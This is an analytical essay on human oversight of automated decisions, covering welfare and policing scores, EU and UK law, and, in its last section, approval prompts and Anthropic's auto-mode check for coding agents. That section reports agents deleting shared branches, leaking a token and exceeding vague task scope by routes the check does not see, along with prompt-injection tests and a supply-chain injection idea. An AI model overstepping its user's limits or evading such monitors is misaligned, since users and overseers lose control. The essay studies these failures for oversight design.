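Justification rules probably affect these rates too. Eticas recommends that officers add a written justification to the VioGén score, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. If officers had to do this in every case, agreeing with the score would take as much work as disagreeing. Allegheny County's 2019 rule required supervisors to write something only when they rejected the high-risk default, which made agreeing easier. The county did this because, before it had the tool, its screeners had screened out one in four of the highest-risk reports.

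Allegheny's screeners felt some of the same pressure as the Polish clerks. The county's review describes interviews by Kawakami and co-authors in which some screeners said they felt pushed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They didn't know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly altered details to find out. But they had the caller's story and the family's records, and their supervisors regularly approved their overrides, whereas the Polish clerks had little time and feared their supervisors, among other things.

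### Professionals who oversaw a biased recommender

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, suggests that a high override rate is not reassuring either. The European Union's AI Act expects human oversight to help prevent discrimination, and the researchers tested whether it does.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair"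 models left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave them a fair model, a generic model or no model, told them which kind they had, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen added well or repaid more money.

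Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. That is very little, since choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the model's recommendation half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more money by following every recommendation.

The biased advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Those without a model somewhat favoured women, those with a fair model showed no such preference, and those with a generic model favoured men. The generic model also biased them against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

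The professionals rejected 45 per cent of the recommendations but still passed on the bias. If they would have agreed with half of the recommendations anyway, the advice changed about one choice in 20. That can be enough to reverse a small preference for women if the changes mostly favour men. To prevent this, the professionals would have had to reject specifically the recommendations that depended on gender or nationality, but they mostly seem to have rejected advice that didn't suit their own preferences.

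Nobody's job or loan was at stake in the experiment, and a bank would give its staff more information about an applicant. The experiment is a poor guide to how often professionals follow advice at work, where an employer may expect them to. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

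### What an override rate can show

An override rate combines the reviewer's catches with their false overrides. With the symbols used earlier for reviewers in general, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes is p × c + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of wrong outputs, c the catch rate and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Very different values can produce the same total. Each of these invented offices handles 1,000 cases and overrides 5 per cent of them:

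| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful staff | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Poor system, staff who override only the obvious errors | 300 | 45 | 5 | 260 |
| Poor system, staff who override at random | 300 | 15 | 35 | 320 |

A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these offices apart. The second row also covers two kinds of staff who need different help. Some may not notice the other 255 errors because they barely look. Others may notice many of them and accept the output anyway, because an override takes ten minutes they don't have or could get them into trouble. More training might help the first group but would do little for the second.

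The Polish override rate of under 1 per cent is a little easier to interpret than the Spanish one, because it limits how many errors clerks can have corrected. A points system based on fixed answers very probably got more than 1 profile in 100 wrong, in which case clerks must have let some errors through. The clerks' reasons also suggest that overriding was burdensome. For VioGén, the published figures don't show whether officers agree with 95 per cent of scores after thinking about them or simply leave them as they are.

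The most useful data would come from cases where the output is known to be wrong, as in Allegheny. If staff change wrong outputs no more often than right ones, their overrides are not an effective safeguard against errors. An agency can test this without waiting for a fault by inserting old cases with deliberately altered scores into training exercises, though staff may be more careful if they suspect a test.

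To find out whether staff disagree with a score but don't dare to act, an agency can have them record their own judgement before they see it. Allegheny's screeners once did something similar when they rated each report for risk and for the severity of the threat. A 2018 study by Chouldechova and co-authors found that the screeners' decisions followed these ratings more closely than the tool's score. If the Polish clerks had recorded many disagreements but changed only 1 per cent of profiles, that would have pointed to pressure or lack of time.

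The effect of making overrides harder can also show up near a threshold. A family that scores 17 is probably much like one that scores 18, but a screener who doesn't want to investigate the second needs a supervisor's approval. A sudden jump in investigations at 18 would therefore show how much the rule changes decisions. The effort of getting approval and the words "high-risk" on the screen could both contribute to that jump. The county could separate their effects by showing the label for a while without requiring approval.

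It is harder to establish whether the overrides were right. An agency can take people with the same initial score and compare how often they came to harm when staff overrode it and when they did not. But if Spanish police raise a woman's score and then protect her well, the override may prevent harm and so look unnecessary.

In 2024, Allegheny County said it planned to tell screeners which of their overrides improve decisions and which make them worse. It can check decisions to screen families in against what investigators find, but nobody visits the families who are screened out, so for them it has to rely on later reports and hospital records. The county's 2019 evaluation used new reports made within 60 days, and found that accuracy for screened-out children may have fallen slightly after the county introduced the tool.

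## European law on human intervention in automated decisions

The screeners in Allegheny County could overrule a score because their employer let them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sometimes gives people affected by an automated decision a legal right to have a person involved. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for organisations that sell and use AI systems, but its rules on human oversight do not apply yet.

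### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. The EU's highest court treats the article as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

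As an exception, a company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In all three cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

A human can intervene after an automated decision, as a safeguard for the person affected, or before the decision is made. Intervening beforehand can take the decision outside Article 22, because it is then no longer "solely" automated. The company avoids the prohibition, and the person loses the specific right to contest the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to appoint a reviewer even if they have little interest in what the reviewer thinks.

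According to European regulators' guidance, quoted in lecture slides by Zwenne (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, adds from the same guidance that the intervention must be more than symbolic and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

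SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

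The dispute led to *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The court set out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person.

SCHUFA's software calculated the score without human involvement, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score could count as a decision. The court held that it could if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score determined the outcome even though the bank sent the refusal.

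The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank would have to explain it without knowing how it was calculated. The court treated the score itself as the decision, which made SCHUFA, the company that understands the calculation, responsible for explaining it.

The court did not define how strongly a bank has to rely on a score. The finding about "almost all cases" concerns how often banks followed low scores. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether staff thought about each score. To show that its staff make the decisions, a bank would need other evidence, such as records of what they looked at and examples of low-scoring applicants they accepted.

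The SCHUFA judgment could apply well beyond credit. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the profiles their software produced, which also looks like strong reliance. A court might treat the Polish arrangement differently, though, because the software and the clerks belonged to the same public service, whereas the judges in SCHUFA were partly concerned with a chain of separate companies.

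### The reviewers at Uber

A group of London drivers sued Uber and a rival, Ola, in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked, but the Dutch court read the GDPR as granting a right to such an explanation only when a decision was solely automated.

Uber replied that people had been involved. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, its software flagged suspicious behaviour and two members of a risk team then assessed the case under internal protocols. A lower court had accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not, and found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court (2023) quotes the ruling. (The author of that summary, the barrister Jacob Turner, had assisted the drivers' lawyers.)

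A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers follow the same protocol and see the same fraud signals, because neither has much opportunity to learn that the software has misread a detour or a cancelled trip. The drivers could have supplied that information, but Uber closed their accounts without contacting them personally. A meaningful review would have needed a source of facts besides the software's alert. Allegheny's screeners, by comparison, could draw on the caller's report and the family's records.

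The appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests but rejected one driver's. Metikoš explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

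Metikoš thinks the Dutch court defined the right to an explanation too narrowly. An algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes, and the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation. Austria's data protection authority had ordered an explanation in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch court's reading, adding a competent reviewer could leave a driver knowing less about why they lost their job.

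In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over other account closures. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It denies that it ever automated permanent removals and calls the fine disproportionate, noting that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

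In a collective claim, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses who gets the ride. Human review is harder here than for account closures, which a person can review over several days, because nobody can usefully review the allocation of a ride while the passenger waits. If the claim succeeds, Uber will need one of the article's three exceptions, since a reviewer for each ride would be only a formality.

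### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 of the GDPR leaves open how a company should equip its reviewers. Article 14 of the AI Act is more detailed, but it applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and dismissing workers, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Coding tools and programs that draft reports mostly fall outside this category.

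The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply the system so that the overseers can do five things, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

Overseers must understand the system's capacities and limits and be able to monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results. An average accuracy figure is not enough for this. A loan officer, for example, needs to know which kinds of applicants the system misjudges in order to review their applications more carefully.

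The AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias is unusual for a law because it concerns a tendency in their own minds. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that awareness is hard to enforce and that much of the bias comes from how the job is designed. A warning is unlikely to be enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment passed on a model's bias even after being told that it might lead them to discriminate.

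The person overseeing the system needs to interpret its output correctly. They can easily misread a score for the risk that a court will remove a child as a score for the risk of harm. The provider can reduce such mistakes by stating exactly what the score predicts.

The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to decide against using the system at all in a particular situation. These powers do little if the overseer is afraid to use them, as the Polish clerks were.

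The EU AI Act calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Providers therefore have to work out what a safe state would be, which is easy for a hiring program and hard for a system that moves or keeps a patient alive.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule addresses false matches, which can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Since both people see the same image, they may make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these areas include many of the cases where a false match would do most harm.

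### Providers, deployers and dates

Article 26 of the Act requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.

This division is sensible, but it can leave an important part of the job undone. The provider knows the system's error rates but doesn't control how many cases a reviewer gets per hour, while the deployer controls the workload but may not know how quickly accuracy drops as the workload rises. If a clerk has two minutes per file, the provider can reasonably claim to have built a system that people could oversee, and the deployer can claim to have appointed a trained person with the authority to object, even though neither may have checked whether two minutes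 is enough.

These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them shortly before they were due to take effect in August 2026, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies now |
| AI Act oversight duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
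| The same duties for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts | From 2 August 2028 |
| The European Commission's new wording for Article 22 | Proposed in November 2025 |

The Act as passed in 2024 also exempted systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, but required those used by public authorities to comply by 2030. Some systems may therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years after it takes effect.

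A provider that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the law. Laux said in a February 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the international standards body ISO was working on a standard for human oversight but was not close to finishing it. Until such standards exist, a provider must decide for itself what "effectively" means. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

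The Commission's proposal for Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed, much the same as the current exceptions. The main practical change is that a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a rejected loan applicant can argue that the lender didn't need to automate because loan officers could have made the decision. The proposal would remove that argument, though the applicant could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

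### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

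The test resembles the one in the European guidance, but it is now in the statute, and ministers can make regulations defining what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Uber's two reviewers would probably have done badly under it too, because the fraud alert came from profiling and the reviewers seem to have added little.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain, where companies may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British firm therefore has less reason than an EU firm to hire reviewers just to avoid a ban. It may instead spend the money on staff who handle complaints. That could be an improvement if people who are wrongly refused complain, but many won't, especially if they don't know that anything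 went wrong.

### Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules assume that a suitable person can make an automated decision safer or fairer. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies from around the world.

Green begins by observing that governments recognise an algorithm can be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for unusual cases, but permit its use on condition that a person is involved. This fairly describes Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is meant to address risks that remain after the system's other safeguards.

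He then argues that people can't do what these policies require, because they follow wrong advice, reject right advice and let their prejudices influence which advice they follow. The experiments on clinicians and recruiters largely support this, but "can't" is too strong. Allegheny's screeners seem to have resisted many of the scores that were too low, so some people in some jobs probably do notice errors. A safer claim is that nobody should assume oversight works until someone has measured it.

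If the overseer fails, the algorithm's faults remain. Green goes further and argues that the public is then worse off than with no overseer, because the presence of a person makes a flawed system look acceptable. Laux mentions studies that support this last point, in which people trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the caseworker who has the last word. When something goes wrong, it can blame the caseworker, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

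The conclusion depends heavily on what a government would do without the oversight rule. If it would drop the faulty algorithm, the rule does harm by keeping the algorithm in use. If it would run the same algorithm unchecked, even a reviewer who catches a third of the errors may be worth having, provided they don't introduce more. Green's evidence on reviewers can't show which is more likely, and the answer probably differs between an unpopular welfare program and a little-known fraud filter.

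Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the agency's case before the system goes into use. He doesn't want governments simply to remove the reviewers.

### Testing the overseer

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this and reply that the failures come from poor design. Laux, who also helped write the framework by Gaube and colleagues, contrasts two ways an employer can check an overseer. It can hand the person two sheets of paper explaining that bias is bad and tick a box to record the instruction, or it can test whether the person works differently after reading them. He admits that testing is slow and expensive.

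If a system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a reviewer has to check about 2,500 cases to encounter 50 errors, so a tester would have to plant errors instead. Even then, a reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate between 67 and 89 per cent. A test of this size can identify a reviewer who approves everything, but it can't reliably distinguish a good reviewer from a fairly good one. Testing a whole team and pooling the results would show more clearly how well people in that job catch errors, which should matter most in law.

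Reviewers can't detect some errors by looking at a single case. Laux gives the example of a hiring program that is supposed to invite women at a rate at least 80 per cent as high as men's. From ten men and ten women, it invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the program has broken the rule, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter could reasonably attribute the shortfall to chance. If the program invited 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

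This is a good reason to organise oversight in the layers that Gaube and colleagues describe. An analyst who sees months of decisions can detect such a pattern, so the recruiter no longer has to judge group fairness from a few files.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that oversight is hopeless. But it differs little from Green's practical point, since both put the burden on organisations to show that their arrangements work. European law only partly imposes this burden. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it and to describe their oversight measures, but they can describe the measures accurately even if the measures catch no errors.

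### Other reasons to want a person

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often want a human involved for reasons other than correcting errors, but fail to say which reasons. They warn against assuming that a person and a machine will simply combine their strengths. They distinguish nine roles that a person might play, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of those affected, being accountable for the outcome, giving reasons for it, and slowing the process down.

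Article 22 may matter to people even when a decision stands, because being able to state their case to a person means they are treated as more than a row of data. Uber's reviewers may have been right about many of the alleged frauds, but they did not let the drivers state their case.

These purposes can conflict with accuracy. Suppose Uber's software closes 1,000 drivers' accounts for fraud, 20 of them wrongly. Uber then lets every affected driver speak to someone with the power to reverse the closure, who reinstates 15 of the honest drivers but also 25 dishonest ones. The number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 30, so by that measure the hearings do harm. But 15 people regain their livelihoods, and the other 5 honest drivers at least get a chance to explain. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch can't settle whether these benefits justify reinstating 25 fraudsters, because that is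 a question about values.

Dignity and accountability can also easily be used to justify keeping a reviewer who achieves nothing, so each needs its own test. A reviewer who is there to give the individual a hearing has to listen to them and be able to change the result. Accountability requires that the responsible person have real control over the system. This is usually a manager who chose the system and set the workload, and seldom the clerk who had two minutes to read the file.

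## Developers who approve the actions of coding agents

Coding tools mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, so the companies that make them decide which actions their users can approve. A *coding agent* is a language model connected to a programmer's files and command line. The programmer types a request, such as "fix the login bug", and the agent reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests and continues until it finishes or needs an answer. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds in Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes.

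An agent with a command line can do almost anything its user can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some incidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

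The usual safeguard is an approval prompt. Before the agent runs a command that could change something, the program shows the user the command and waits for an answer. The user can allow it once, allow all commands of that kind from then on, or refuse. If the user doesn't answer, the agent does nothing, so the fallback state is harmless.

### What developers do with the prompts

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that prompts in commercial products typically show a raw command on a single line, which leaves the user to work out its effect. Such a prompt can be almost useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. The same paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had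 contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative, with a few reports involving both.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default, though respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

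People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that, in a much smaller group of 16 users, 3 read the prompts carefully and 13 clicked "Always Allow" to dismiss them.

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people who must approve a long series of mostly harmless requests stop paying attention to them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of approval prompts, and later reported 97 per cent. As with the drug alerts that doctors override, a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably fine. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of Claude Code's command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands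 run without asking. Many of those rules covered any Python or similar script, which amounts to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

Three quarters of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle the prompts they see, but it doesn't protect against dangerous commands that look harmless.

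### From prompts to an automated check

Anthropic's answer was *auto mode*, in which a second language model reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as an opt-in preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, although users who had chosen another setting kept it. Large companies and API customers still had to switch it on, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283 auto mode is the starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. Auto mode will therefore probably also review actions for many people who have never written code.

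Most actions never reach the check. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't bias the check toward approval.

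The check works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's early tests, it stopped 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions by the company's staff. The second stage reasons at more length about the blocked actions and releases most of them, which cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent. It also released some dangerous actions, raising the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

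When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user for permission. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If nobody is present to answer, the program stops. Users can also keep some decisions for themselves by setting rules that forbid a command or require a prompt, because these rules apply before the check does, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

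By then the agent has stopped, and the user can see from the repeated blocks that something is wrong. But a developer who left the agent running an hour ago has to work out what it was doing before deciding whether the next command is safe.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode in which a separate agent approves or refuses requests to act outside the *sandbox*, the isolated area of the computer where Codex works. OpenAI separated the roles because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle. If the reviewer refuses a request, Codex must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the main agent gains no new powers.

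### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether the swap makes users safer, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The researchers also tested the automated check on the same commands.

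The testers stopped 143 of the commands and the check stopped 937. Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

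The testers' catch rate was 13.6 per cent and the check's was 89.0 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

The testers added little to the check, partly because they caught so few commands and partly because they tended to miss the same ones. They stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the check caught (15 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5 per cent). If their chance of noticing a command had been the same in both groups, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Together, the testers and the check would then have caught 90.5 per cent of the commands, which is still a small gain for the effort of reading every prompt.

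The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is very likely the main reason. The later figures may also include a larger share of careless testers, because people who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner.

The six extra catches are a poor estimate of what a person could add under better conditions, because these testers had to answer a stream of harmless prompts, which wears down attention. A developer who gets only two prompts a day, both for serious actions, might do much better, but Anthropic didn't test that.

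### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that can run for hours without stopping. It also had a stake in which commands counted as "clearly dangerous". Its check is built to stop commands that destroy data or leak secrets, so a different selection of commands might have narrowed the gap.

The testers had less reason to care than a developer at work, because the files weren't theirs and they would have lost nothing if the test environment had been ruined. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful in general, but they had no particular reason to look for dangerous commands. Developers guarding their own company's database would probably catch more than one in seven, although the 97 per cent approval rate suggests that they don't read very closely either.

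Anthropic also published no figures for false overrides, either for how often the testers refused a harmless command or for how often the check would have blocked one in the same sessions. Its earlier figure of 0.4 per cent is a rough estimate of the check's false-block rate. At that rate, and with a catch rate of 89 per cent, the break-even formula used earlier for reviewers in general, f / (c + f), implies that the check stops more dangerous actions than harmless ones only if more than about 1 action in 220 is dangerous. Most of its blocks may therefore be false. That is tolerable here because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false block, whereas a missed command can destroy a week's work.

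*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both how often people allowed actions they should have blocked and how often they blocked actions they should have allowed. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the day's tasks required.

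Those people did over four times as well as Anthropic's testers, for several likely reasons. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, including questionnaires. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so saying no was a normal part of the task. "Overreach" is also a milder standard than "dangerous". For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have wanted.

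Yan also tested a version in which a model approved some actions automatically and sent the rest to the user. The model sent the user all seven cases of overreach, along with three actions that the tasks required. The users then approved 46 per cent of the overreach. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three of the eleven required actions. This is a good argument for letting a person decide the doubtful cases, even if they decide many of them badly.

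### Results outside the experiment

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. Anthropic used a model to grade how much harm the agent had done that the user had not clearly requested. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

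These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. The same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode. The real counts may favour auto mode. Developers also choose which mode to use. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto explains that he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage, whoever reviews them.

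The check's miss rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 5.7 per cent of artificial attempts to leak data, 11 per cent of the commands in the tester study and 17 per cent of the 52 real cases. With so few real cases, the true rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, attacked the check for two weeks. Anthropic then improved it, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The rate also fell on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never been given.

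Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test. They gave Claude Code deliberately vague tasks, with a clear aim but an unclear permitted scope. An early version of the check missed most of the actions that exceeded that scope, partly because agents often achieved the same effect by editing files inside the project folder, which the check doesn't examine. The researchers don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because their tasks were much harder than everyday use. But vague requests are also common in everyday work, so the result matters for anyone who gives an agent a loose instruction and leaves it unsupervised.

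Another danger is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it will read. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try this 720 times, and no attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Without auto mode's check, only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the same models succeeded on average, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves.

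Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepts that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that 11 per cent of the planted commands still got past it, and he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He would rather keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm, a protection that doesn't depend on a person or a program recognising a bad command.

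### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users had moved away from approving individual actions well before auto mode became the default. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times.

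Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The figures fit that interpretation, but experienced users could also interrupt more often without being more vigilant, because someone who has switched off the prompts has no other way to stop the agent. The two groups may also differ in more than experience, since people who dislike the tool will have given up long before their 750th session.

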